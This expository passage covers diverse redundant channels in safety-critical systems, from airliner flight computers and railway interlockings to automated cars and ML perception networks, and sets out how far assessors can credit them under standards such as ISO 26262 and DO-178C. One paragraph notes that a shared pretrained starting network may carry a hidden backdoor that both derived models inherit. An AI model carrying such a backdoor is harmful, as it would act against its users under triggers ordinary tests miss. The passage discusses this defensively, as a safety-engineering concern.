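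Robot experiments provide some measured support for the general point. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) examines two existing safeguards that check plans against a written specification. In RoboGuard, a language model writes the specification, and every harmful plan that got through did so because of a mistake in that specification. SafePlan runs several checks in sequence, but they all use one specification that nothing has checked for safety. If that specification permits the robot to light a candle under a curtain, each check will pass the plan, whichever model runs the check.

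## Diverse channels in service

Airliners, railways and nuclear reactors have used diverse software for decades. Each channel in these systems, meaning a complete path from input to output, often has its own computer and power supply as well as its own program. Designers of automated cars have also begun to combine dissimilar channels, but their systems have a much shorter operating history.

### Two airliners

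On an Airbus A320, computers connect the pilots' controls to the surfaces that steer the aircraft. Powell and colleagues describe each computer as having two lanes with differently designed programs. Both lanes calculate the same commands from the same inputs, but only the control lane drives the surfaces. The monitor lane checks the control lane's results against its own, and if they diverge, the computer disconnects its output.

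Four computers can control pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose, but only one does so at a time. That computer regularly signals to the others that it is working. If the signals stop, the next computer in a fixed order takes over without a noticeable jerk.

Two of the four are Elevator and Aileron Computers and two are Spoiler and Elevator Computers. The two types have different processors and manufacturers, and each type has its own pair of programs, so there are four pitch control programs in all. If a design fault makes one computer shut down, the other of the same type may well shut down on the same demand because it runs the same two programs, but a computer of the other type is more likely to keep running. If all four stop, the pilots still have a limited manual backup.

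A calculation by Bishop helps explain why a designer might prefer pairs of programs to a vote among three. Suppose each program has a 90 per cent chance of being free of faults and, pessimistically, that all faulty programs fail in the same way. A vote of three can go wrong if at least two programs are faulty, which has a probability of 2.8 per cent. A pair that shuts down on any disagreement can give a wrong output only if both programs are faulty, which has a probability of 1 per cent. But there is an 18 per cent chance that exactly one of the pair is faulty and will eventually cause a shutdown, so an aircraft needs other pairs to take over.

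The Boeing 777 has less diversity in its programs. According to FlightGlobal, each primary flight computer contains three lanes with different microprocessors and separate power supplies, and all the lanes perform identical calculations. If one lane fails, the computer continues with the other two, and if a second fails, the computer shuts down. An airline may fly the aircraft indefinitely with one of the nine lanes not working, and for some days with two not working if they are in different computers.

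In *Re: Ada / Boeing 777*, a newsgroup post from a Lockheed address, Garlington (1996) recalled from a conference that the lanes run the same source code, translated by three different compilers for three different processors. If this one person's recollection is right, the different compilers and processors protect against a fault in any one of them, but a mistake in the source code would affect all nine lanes.

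### Railways and reactors

An interlocking prevents a station's signals and points from sending two trains onto the same track. At Rome's Termini station, the interlocking uses three computer sections that decide by majority vote. Different teams wrote the sections' application software in different languages. The sections also encode their data differently, store it at different memory addresses, and have separate power supplies.

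If one section disagrees with the other two, a separate hardware device cuts power to that section's transmitter so that it can no longer send commands to the track. The remaining two must then agree with each other. If section A failed but stayed connected, and B later failed in the same way, they would outvote C, which is still correct. With A excluded, B's failure shows up as a disagreement with C, and the system can stop safely. Engineers can diagnose A while it is excluded and reconnect it later.

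Voting works well for interlockings because their inputs and outputs are mostly on or off. But Bishop mentions a case like the crate in the corridor, in which two trains approach the same stretch of track. Stopping either train is equally safe, so the versions must agree on which one to stop. The vote must also cover the whole set of signals at once, because voting on each signal separately could combine parts of two incompatible decisions.

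Canada's CANDU reactors have two diverse computer systems, each of which triggers its own shutdown mechanism, so no voter has to choose between them. Near the threshold for a shutdown, either decision is acceptable, and a small disagreement only delays the shutdown until conditions change. Aircraft control computers can also tolerate small differences in their calculations, because each new measurement of the aircraft's movement tends to bring the results back together.

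Bishop considers N-version programming viable where the requirements are well established and there is no very different way to do the job, as in railway interlocking. The requirements for a delivery robot are much less well established.

### When the channels cause the trouble

On 14 June 2020, a China Airlines Airbus A330 lost all three of its primary flight control computers within seconds of touching down at Taipei. AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020* (2021) reproduces the Taiwanese investigators' findings. At touchdown, the computers switched to the rules for steering on the ground. The first computer's control and monitor lanes were unusually far out of step at that moment, and the pilot was pressing the rudder pedals, so the lanes calculated rudder commands that differed by more than the permitted amount. The computer shut down. The second and third computers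 took over in turn, but their lanes were also out of step, and they shut down too.

A small delay between two lanes can make their commands differ even when both follow the specification. For example, if a pedal movement changes the rudder command by 20 degrees per second (an illustrative figure) and one lane reads the pedal a tenth of a second after the other, their commands differ by 2 degrees. The consistent comparison problem concerns similar disagreements between correct programs.

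Without the three computers, the aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The pilots braked manually and stopped about 9 metres before the end of the runway. Aviation Safety Network records that all 87 people on board were safe. The main control surfaces still worked in a simpler mode, but everything used to slow the aircraft, except the manual brakes, depended on primary computers with the same weakness.

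Daniels (2021), in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, also blames lanes that were not synchronised closely enough. Powell and colleagues list the A330 among the aircraft with diverse lanes, but this diversity was not the cause, because two copies of one program might have disagreed in the same way. The incident is evidence against comparing lanes with a tight threshold, a method designers also use to detect hardware faults.

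This triple failure is also an example of dependent failure. Airbus found no other triple failure at touchdown in 8.7 million flights by A330s and A340s with this type of rudder control. If the three computers failed independently, each would have to fail on about one landing in 206 to produce one triple failure in that many flights, and airlines would surely have noticed.

The Space Shuttle's programs did differ. Its four primary computers ran one program, and a fifth ran a backup that another company had written. During the first launch attempt, in April 1981, the backup could not synchronise with the primary computers because of a rare timing error at start-up. NASA postponed the launch by two days, although nothing was wrong with the vehicle itself.

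Comparison can also fail to raise an alarm when it should. *In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes a 2008 accident on a Qantas A330 at 37,000 feet. One of the three units that supply air and motion data began sending false spikes. Two minutes later the primary computers pitched the nose down, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers.

The aircraft had three sources of data, but repeated spikes from one of them could still cause a nose-down command in one very specific situation. ATSB (2011) attributes this to a limitation in the computers' algorithm for processing the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Airbus redesigned the algorithm. If both lanes followed the same algorithm, they would have calculated much the same command, and comparing them would not have revealed the error. Bishop warns that relying too heavily on software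 diversity may produce programs that closely follow a wrong specification. He suggests diversity at a higher level, such as a protection system that works on a different principle.

### What a service record can prove

Data from real operation would be better evidence than experiments or models, but Powell and colleagues know of few analyses of such data. These analyses require very specific information about events that engineers hope will be very rare, so collecting it takes a long time.

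A clean record limits how often the whole system can plausibly fail. When Airbus reviewed its experience, the relevant A330s and A340s had flown 44.3 million hours. If none had suffered a triple failure at touchdown in that time, one could be 99 per cent confident that the average rate was below one in 9.6 million flight hours. But nobody could tell from the same record how often a single lane had been wrong, or therefore calculate how much the second lane had helped.

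Investigators can credit diverse programs with a success only if one program contained a design error, the other did not, and the difference prevented harm. Counting computer shutdowns is not enough, because some come from broken parts, which a second copy would also have detected, and some are false alarms. After the Taipei landing, technicians found no fault in the first computer. Its stored fault message indicated a problem in the comparison between lanes rather than in the hardware, but only a full investigation explained why the lanes had disagreed.

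If both programs make the same mistake, their outputs match and the computer keeps running, so a count of shutdowns may leave out the most important failures. Engineers learn of the mistake only if the aircraft behaves strangely enough for someone to investigate.

Comparing aircraft types also cannot isolate the effect of diverse programs. Besides diverse programs, the A320 has different processors, several control surfaces that can do similar jobs, and a manual backup. The 777 differs from it in many other ways, so even a large difference between their records would not show how much a second program helped.

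### Early robots

Early autonomous robots failed so often that researchers could measure their reliability within days. One museum-guide robot averaged 4.6 hours between failures, and software caused 96 per cent of them. Perfect hardware would have raised the average only to 4.8 hours, while perfect software would have raised it to 115 hours.

Spare processors would not have solved this robot's problems. The figures do not show that a second domain model would have solved them either, because a program that crashes may need only a restart. The figures are also too old to use in estimating the reliability of a present-day robot.

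### Two perception channels in one car

Mobileye, a developer of automated driving systems, gives its vehicles one perception channel that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes how each channel has to sense everything and build a complete model of the surroundings by itself. In many other vehicles, each type of sensor covers certain parts of the surroundings, and the software combines their data into one model.

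Mobileye has filmed its test vehicles driving with cameras alone and, in Jerusalem at night, with the full two-channel system. The films show that the camera channel can guide a car on the filmed routes, but they provide little evidence of how often it fails. Mobileye now plans to use the design more widely. Its *Autonomous Driving* page lists an announcement of 16 June 2026 that the company would set up its own robotaxi business, and TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* describes sensing systems that "continuously validate one another".

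Mobileye claims two main advantages for separate channels. Validating each channel would take only tens of thousands of hours of data, whereas a system that merges the sensors' data early would need hundreds of millions of hours after each software update. A car could also continue safely if one channel failed.

The first claim depends on multiplying the two channels' failure rates, and the company's diagram puts a multiplication sign between the channels. Suppose, for illustration, that the target is one perception failure in 100 million hours and each channel fails in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, which meets the target. But if the radar and lidar channel fails in 1 per cent of the hours in which the camera channel fails, the joint rate is one failure in a million hours, a hundred times the target.

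Tens of thousands of hours are too few to distinguish these cases. In 30,000 hours, the camera channel would fail about three times, which is not enough to show whether 1 per cent of its failures are shared. To be 99 per cent confident that the overlap is below 1 per cent, the developers would need about 460 camera failures with none shared, which would take 4.6 million hours. Full independence would mean an overlap of one in 10,000, and confirming that would take about 460 million hours, the same time it would take to test the pair directly against its target.

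Separate channels may still make validation easier. Developers can test each one alone and find weaknesses that the other would have hidden, and they can concentrate joint tests on conditions such as fog and spray. But any claim of a low joint failure rate then depends on an engineering argument about which weaknesses the channels share, as well as on the test data.

The claim about driving on after a failure holds only if the car can recognise that a channel has failed. This is easy if a camera stops sending images. But a camera channel that overlooks a pedestrian appears to be working normally, so the car has to decide whether to rely on the radar and lidar instead.

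How much the backup has to cover also depends on what the car must do next. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, note that continuing a journey may require different hardware from stopping safely. They also check each direction around the vehicle separately, since a car can keep a capability overall but lose it where it is needed. For example, lidar might replace the cameras ahead of the car but not beside it. Their study uses a generic vehicle with invented parameters, and they say that engineers must model correlated sensor failures separately.

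### A learned driver and a conventional one

The Mercedes-Benz CLA has two sets of driving software. NVIDIA, which supplies them, describes one as an end-to-end AI system, meaning that a single learned system turns sensor data into driving decisions. It says this system does the core driving, while a parallel "classical" system adds "redundancy and safety guardrails". NVIDIA claims that the two together provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

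Combining a trained system with programmed rules is close to the mixing of methods that Littlewood and Miller modelled. Situations that were rare in the training data are not necessarily those the rules' programmers never considered, but an unusual load falling from a lorry could be both.

How the car chooses between the two systems matters as much as their diversity. Two safe drivers may pass a parked van at different distances, so simply comparing the systems' outputs would cause many false alarms. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the system's parts. This evaluator may act as the adjudicator. If it tests each proposed action against safety limits, the arrangement would resemble Simplex more than a vote.

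NVIDIA also points to the CLA's top safety award from Euro NCAP, an independent organisation that tests new cars. The award is evidence that the car protects people well, and NVIDIA attributes part of the score to features that avoid or soften accidents. But the award covers the whole car, including how it withstands a crash. It was not based on a comparison with a CLA lacking the classical system, so it cannot show what that second system contributes.

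In the CLA, the human driver remains responsible and serves as another, very different channel, but some later vehicles are due to operate without one. *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, an NVIDIA announcement by Soares, describes a new S-Class that will also run the end-to-end and classical systems in parallel and is meant to support future robotaxi services. Unless someone recorded the cases in which both systems failed together and the driver stepped in, years of good results in supervised cars would not show how often this had happened.

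### A disabled channel and identical fleets

The best-known fatal accident involving an automated test car shows how a useful second channel can be lost. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and did not correctly predict her path. When the software recognised the danger, it delayed its response for one second because Uber had programmed it to do so to avoid reacting to false alarms.

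The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which a different company had designed. Uber had disabled it during automated driving to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. In Volvo's later simulations of 20 variations of the accident, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

These are a manufacturer's simulations of one situation, so they cannot give a rate of coincident failure. They suggest that the Volvo system could often have handled a demand on which Uber's software failed. To run both systems together, the engineers would have had to prevent interference between them and decide which had priority when their commands conflicted. A human safety driver was also supposed to intervene, but she was not watching the road.

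In other incidents, the copies of the software ran in separate vehicles. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and according to Waymo, the cars' software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. The cars had cameras, radar and lidar, but the different sensors could not correct a mistake in prediction. Both cars ran the same software, so they made the same mistake, as the two inertial reference systems on Ariane 501 had done.

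A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 affected many more vehicles at once. Waymo cars stopped at or near intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark, adding to the congestion. Waymo explained that its cars treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. So many cars asked at the same time that the replies were delayed.

Each car may have been right to stop and ask for help. The reliability models would not capture this problem because they count failures per car, and the cars shared both their software and their support staff. Diverse channels inside each car would not have prevented it if every car still needed the same staff. Fleets with different software might have spread their requests differently, but more staff or a rule requiring fewer confirmations would have been a more direct remedy.

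### Measuring coincident failure on the road

To find out how often two channels fail together, developers would have to store both channels' outputs before the software combines them, and know what was really there. Analysts can often establish this later, because an object that was unclear at 80 metres may be obvious at 20. For each situation, they could record whether neither, one or both channels had failed, and how the adjudicator responded. The results would have to include the distance driven in each kind of weather, traffic and light, and the software version, since an update can change how often the channels fail together.

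The choice of recordings matters as much as their number. Besides saving data when the channels disagree or the car brakes hard, developers need a random sample of ordinary driving, which people or independent sensors check for objects that both channels missed. Without that sample, the collection leaves out occasions when both channels overlooked the same pedestrian and nothing happened.

A statistical estimate cannot replace that check. Suppose the camera channel finds 990 pedestrians, the radar and lidar channel finds 980, and 975 of these are the same people. Together the channels have found 995 people. A standard method for estimating hidden populations gives a total of 990 × 980 / 975, or 995.08, which suggests that they missed almost nobody. But the method assumes that the channels miss people independently. If both had also missed ten other people in heavy spray, the three counts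 would be the same.

Perception is easier to measure than driving decisions. When the channels produce driving decisions, only one takes effect, so analysts have to simulate what would have happened after the other. The simulation must include how other road users would have reacted, and its errors could easily be larger than a small difference between two driving systems.

US regulators require developers to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. These reports describe the vehicle's behavior and the resulting damage, but not the separate outputs of its channels. Developers who record each channel's output could count coincident failures, but none seems to publish such counts.

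## What safety analysts and standards conclude

Developers rarely publish how often their channels fail together, but someone has to decide whether a robot is safe enough to use. Assessors usually work from a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the case relies on diverse channels, the assessor has to judge how much the second channel adds. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) wrote *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* to help assessors make that judgment for conventional software. The review by Littlewood and colleagues reports clear evidence that diversity in conventional software gives some gain over a single version, but no agreement on the size of that gain.

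### Whether machine learning changes the balance

Madahar and Ashmore (2019), in *Rethinking Diversity in the Context of Autonomous Systems*, argue that diversity may be more worthwhile in autonomous systems than in traditional ones, where it proved difficult and expensive. They argue that machine learning can make diverse versions cheaper to produce, and that diverse versions can also improve an autonomous system's performance because it is hard to specify precisely how the system should behave.

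Training a second network costs less than paying a second team to write a program, but training is only part of the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that collecting and labelling data accounts for 60 per cent of a network's cost, training for 5 per cent and verification for 35 per cent. A second network trained on the same data then adds 40 per cent, just below the 42 to 71 per cent range for the conventional system mentioned earlier. A second network with its own data adds 100 per cent. The cheaper option reuses the data, so it is also more likely to repeat the first network's mistakes. Later experiments support this concern. The traffic-sign networks that Wen and colleagues trained on the same photographs shared 44 per cent of their errors. Researchers have studied the cost saving much less.

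With a precise specification, a second version improves performance only when the first is faulty. Without one, each version reflects its own interpretation of the task. One driving network may be good at roundabouts and another at merging, although neither contains an identifiable mistake. But the robot benefits only if it can tell which version to follow, and the lack of a specification makes that harder too. Results since 2019 are mixed. When Rosales and colleagues combined image classifiers, majority votes were usually less accurate than the best single classifier, but averaging the classifiers' scores did better.

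Improving average performance is also different from protecting against dangerous errors. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) distinguishes ensembles, which aim to improve general performance, from parallel channels, which are meant to catch wrong outputs, for example in unusual cases. An ensemble might raise accuracy on ordinary images by a percentage point and still miss the same rare obstacles as a single model.

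Madahar and Ashmore also consider diversity across a fleet, with different vehicles running different versions. This spreads the risk but does not necessarily reduce it. Suppose each of two versions has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious undiscovered fault, independently of the other. If the whole fleet runs one version, every vehicle has a 10 per cent chance of being affected, and all would be affected together. If half the fleet runs each version, the chance that every vehicle is affected drops to 1 per cent, but the chance that exactly half are affected is 18 per cent. On average, a tenth of the fleet is affected either way. Spreading the risk is still worthwhile if a city could cope with losing half its robotaxis but not all of them. The Waymo incidents in Phoenix and San Francisco illustrate the concern, but they did not test whether running different versions would help.

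### A sound principle without independence

The TIGARS project, a British-Japanese collaboration on the safety of autonomous road vehicles, was more cautious. Bloomfield and colleagues call diversity a sound principle and recommend it, especially for safety mechanisms, but warn developers not to assume that failures are independent. They put the average gain in conventional experiments at one or two orders of magnitude. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov repeat the advice as practical guidance for the University of York. They write that developers can vary the software tools, network architectures and training data, and can have one team build the model and another test it, but should weigh the benefit against the added complexity and the extra opportunities for attackers.

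The TIGARS golf cart's safety monitor used lidar as a second channel to cover the camera's blind spot, but in laboratory tests the lidar sometimes missed an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly. This had not happened in the fully virtual simulator. The cart also had two ways of measuring distance, a stereo camera and lidar, so there was no majority when they disagreed. The designers trusted the lidar more and used the camera as a check. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that giving one channel only an advisory role weakens the benefit of diversity.

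In another trial, the team divided the work of steering a small radio-controlled car among several networks. One network classified the track as straight or corner and passed the task to a specialist network. In offline tests, this arrangement performed significantly better than a single network, although the first network sometimes chose the wrong specialist. The networks differ, but none backs up another, so a wrong choice leaves the car with a specialist trained for a different part of the track.

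Retraining is another difficulty because it can change which failures two channels share. The TIGARS researchers trained a network to recognise attacks in computer traffic and later retrained it with additional data. On 170,603 test sessions, its accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously got right, which the researchers call "regression faults". At exactly 99 per cent accuracy, the retrained network would have made about 1,700 errors, nearly half of them new.

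Retraining a car's camera network might similarly make it more accurate on average but no longer able to compensate for a weakness in the lidar channel. Bloomfield and colleagues did not study this case, but they found no evidence to rule it out. A joint failure rate measured before retraining may therefore not apply afterwards.

Ashmore and colleagues mention that keeping the old network as a second version is an easy way to obtain some diversity, unless the new version fixes a safety problem in the old one. Based on the TIGARS figures, the old and new networks would both be wrong on about 920 sessions, compared with about 40 if their errors were independent. With a perfect adjudicator, the pair would fail about half as often as the new network alone.

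### Whether a shared specification defeats diversity

Regulators have long objected that versions written from the same requirements may share the same mistakes. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, warns that work developers complete before the versions diverge can still cause shared errors. US nuclear guidance also warns that versions written from the same software requirements may not fail independently. Ashmore and colleagues point out that N-version programming cannot correct a wrong requirement.

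A shared specification can also weaken diversity by being unclear. While Boeing was developing the flight controls of the 7J7, a forerunner of the 777's, the separate programming teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. Ashmore and colleagues report that different teams wrote the software for the 777's three types of lane, whereas Garlington recalls that the lanes share source code. In both accounts, most of the dissimilarity comes from the processors and compilers.

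A shared specification limits which mistakes diversity can catch, but a second version can still compensate for slips and misreadings in the first. For learned models, the Safety Critical Systems Club describes the requirements as implicit in the training data. The labels and the stated operating conditions also specify the task, and a project cannot diversify all of these equally well.

Developers can diversify *training data* by collecting it in different cities, with different vehicles and in different years. This protects against a fault in one collection, such as a badly calibrated camera, and each city may supply situations that the other lacks. It helps less with events that are rare everywhere. Suppose a kind of obstacle appears on average once in a million kilometres and each of two teams records 500,000 kilometres. Each team has a 61 per cent chance of never recording the obstacle,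 and there is a 37 per cent chance that neither does. A single team that recorded the whole million kilometres would have the same chance of missing it. Separate collections are worse in one respect, because there is a 48 per cent chance that exactly one team records the obstacle. Only that team's version can then be trained on it, and the adjudicator has to select that version's output over the other's.

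Even large sets of training images contain undocumented assumptions. When the TIGARS researchers placed a picture of a car on a white panel in front of the golf cart, its detector often classified the whole panel as a bed. They suspected that the training images had shown cars in a different context. A second network trained on similar images could easily make the same mistake, even with a different architecture.

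*Labels* can also differ, at least in part. Two groups of labellers will seldom click on the wrong object in the same image, so using both protects against slips. But if both groups are told to ignore people mostly hidden behind parked cars, both networks will learn to ignore them. Giving each group separate instructions would avoid this but make the outputs harder to compare. One network might count a person on a scooter as a pedestrian and the other as a cyclist, and the adjudicator would have to allow for either answer being right.

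*Stated operating conditions*, such as the roads, speeds and weather for which developers intend the vehicle, are the hardest to diversify because both channels have to work wherever the vehicle drives. If only one channel is designed for rain, the vehicle has no second channel in the rain. Developers can still ask separate groups to look for situations that the stated conditions omit, then combine their lists. This diversifies the analysis instead of the versions, and each omission that any group finds can improve both channels.

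The versions can also share a starting network that someone else has already trained, which many developers use to save money. The Safety Critical Systems Club warns that such a network may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in very specific circumstances and that ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal. Two models built on the same network may both inherit it. This is easier to avoid than a shared gap in the operating conditions, because developers can choose different starting networks.

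A safety monitor is another way around the objection because its rules can come from a hazard analysis instead of the training data. The Safety Critical Systems Club describes an arrangement much like Simplex, in which much of the evidence for safety can concern the conventional channel and the switch instead of the learned channel.

Several analysts favour this emphasis on the surrounding system. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that assurance should focus on using AI safely instead of trying to make the AI itself safe. *The Safety of Autonomy* takes the compatible view that established principles, such as removing single points of failure, still apply to autonomous systems, although existing methods need additions and revisions.

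### How road-vehicle standards treat two channels

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, gives each safety requirement an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. Higher levels require more rigorous development.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 lets developers split a requirement between redundant elements and develop each to a lower level. They can split an ASIL D requirement into two at ASIL B, or into one at ASIL C and one at ASIL A. They can also keep the requirement at ASIL D in one element and apply ordinary quality management to the other.

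Suppose a car's requirement to brake for pedestrians is rated ASIL D. Developers could split it into ASIL B requirements for a camera channel and a radar channel, but only if either channel can meet the original requirement alone and the two are sufficiently independent. Running copies of the same program in both channels would not make them independent enough. To show independence, developers carry out a dependent failure analysis. They look for faults that could spread from one channel to the other and for single causes that could disable both, such as a shared power supply, clock, software library or mistaken requirement.

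The split concerns how carefully developers must build each channel. It does not calculate how often the channels fail together, and the targets for random hardware failures still apply to the whole system. *Project Archives*, which summarises a survey of 24 standards and guidelines for intelligent road vehicles, describes their safety requirements as largely qualitative and gives the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 as an example.

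Assigning the whole ASIL D requirement to one element suits a learned component paired with a conventional monitor, because the monitor can be that element. This is realistic when the monitor only has to limit the steering angle. A monitor for pedestrians would have to detect them to the ASIL D standard by itself, which is the task the developers chose a neural network to do.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A camera network that works exactly as its developers built it but fails to detect a pedestrian in low sun has not malfunctioned in this sense. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such shortcomings of the intended function. Under this standard, developers look for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour and try to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous situations. A second type of sensor is then useful to the extent that the two sensors perform poorly in different conditions.

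ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to AI in road vehicles. It covers datasets as well as models and calls for an assurance argument, so an assessor can ask whether two networks have the same gaps in their data. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for an autonomous product but leaves the design to the developer. A developer may argue that diverse networks make the vehicle safer, but must support any independence the argument assumes. None of these four documents gives a standard figure for how much a second learned version reduces the failure rate.

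### The aviation position

Aviation standards give diverse software even less formal credit. DO-178C treats dissimilar versions as protection in addition to its other requirements because, according to Ashmore and colleagues, the degree of dissimilarity is "not usually measurable". Airbus followed the same principle on the A320, developing all four flight control programs to the most stringent level then available and not using their differences to justify less careful work.

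By December 1992, the A320 had flown 1.5 million hours. Once during that time, an air conditioning failure and a batch of components that could not tolerate the heat disabled both of an aircraft's Elevator and Aileron Computers. The Spoiler and Elevator Computers, which used a different processor, took over. This was a success for dissimilar channels, but the fault was in the hardware, so it does not show that different programs would have survived a design fault.

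One criterion in the US military's airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, nevertheless requires the probability of a common mode failure to be extremely remote, with 10⁻⁹ as the default figure. Developers have to verify this by fault tree and hazard analysis, which for software faults still depends on somebody's judgement of how similarly the versions will fail. Nuclear regulators and their technical advisers acknowledge the same limitation in a common position revised in 2022. They base current practice on engineering judgement, with limited support from research.

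Ashmore and colleagues conclude from the A320 and 777 that design diversity "cannot be relied upon" to protect against common software failures. Ashmore also co-wrote the more optimistic 2019 paper, but the two papers' conclusions concern different systems, and the later paper still includes diversity among several protections that engineers should combine. In that paper's ratings, which the researchers call subjective, they expect design diversity to help moderately in two cases relevant to robots: when an unusual situation persists, and when all channels produce wrong outputs that nobody recognises as wrong. They expect extensive and imaginative testing to help more in both cases.

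Rules for learned components in aircraft are still developing. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work with them and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which initially focuses on models that stop learning before they enter service. This restriction makes assessment easier because the weights in an aircraft's two channels at least stay fixed between approved updates.

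### How much credit an assessor could give

Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each fail on one braking demand in 10,000. The table shows how often both would fail on the same demand under different assumptions about how much their failures overlap. The figures are for an adjudicator that always chooses a correct output if there is one.

| Assumption about the overlap | Both channels fail | Gain over one channel |
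|---|---|---|
| Every failure may be shared | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| 44% shared, as in the traffic-sign networks | About 1 in 23,000 | 2.3 times |
| 10% shared | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times |
| 1% shared | 1 in 1 million | 100 times |
| Channels fail independently | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 times |

Without evidence about the overlap, an assessor can guarantee only the figure in the first row. The assessor cannot guarantee the gain of 10 to 100 times suggested by Bloomfield and colleagues' average from conventional experiments, because an average over many pairs does not guarantee the result for any one pair. In the NASA experiment, about one in ten groups of three reduced failures by a fifth or less. The average also comes from conventional programs, and the traffic-sign networks had a much larger overlap. An assessor might reasonably consider a tenfold gain likely for channels with different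 sensors and separate data, but still refuse to let the safety case depend on it.

Test results could justify more credit. If the camera channel handles 44 representative lidar failures without failing, the assessor can be 99 per cent confident that it fails on no more than 10 per cent of them. At one lidar failure in 10,000 demands, collecting 44 takes about 440,000 demands. If the camera fails on one of them, the developers need 64 lidar failures in all, or about 640,000 demands. Supporting a hundredfold gain takes about 460 lidar failures, none of them shared by the camera, as in the Mobileye example.

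Retraining a camera network can introduce regression faults, so the retrained network needs new evidence. If the lidar channel has not changed, the developers can replay the recorded lidar failures through the new network instead of collecting new ones. They must keep those recordings out of its training data, because a network that has learned those 44 situations may still fail in a new one.
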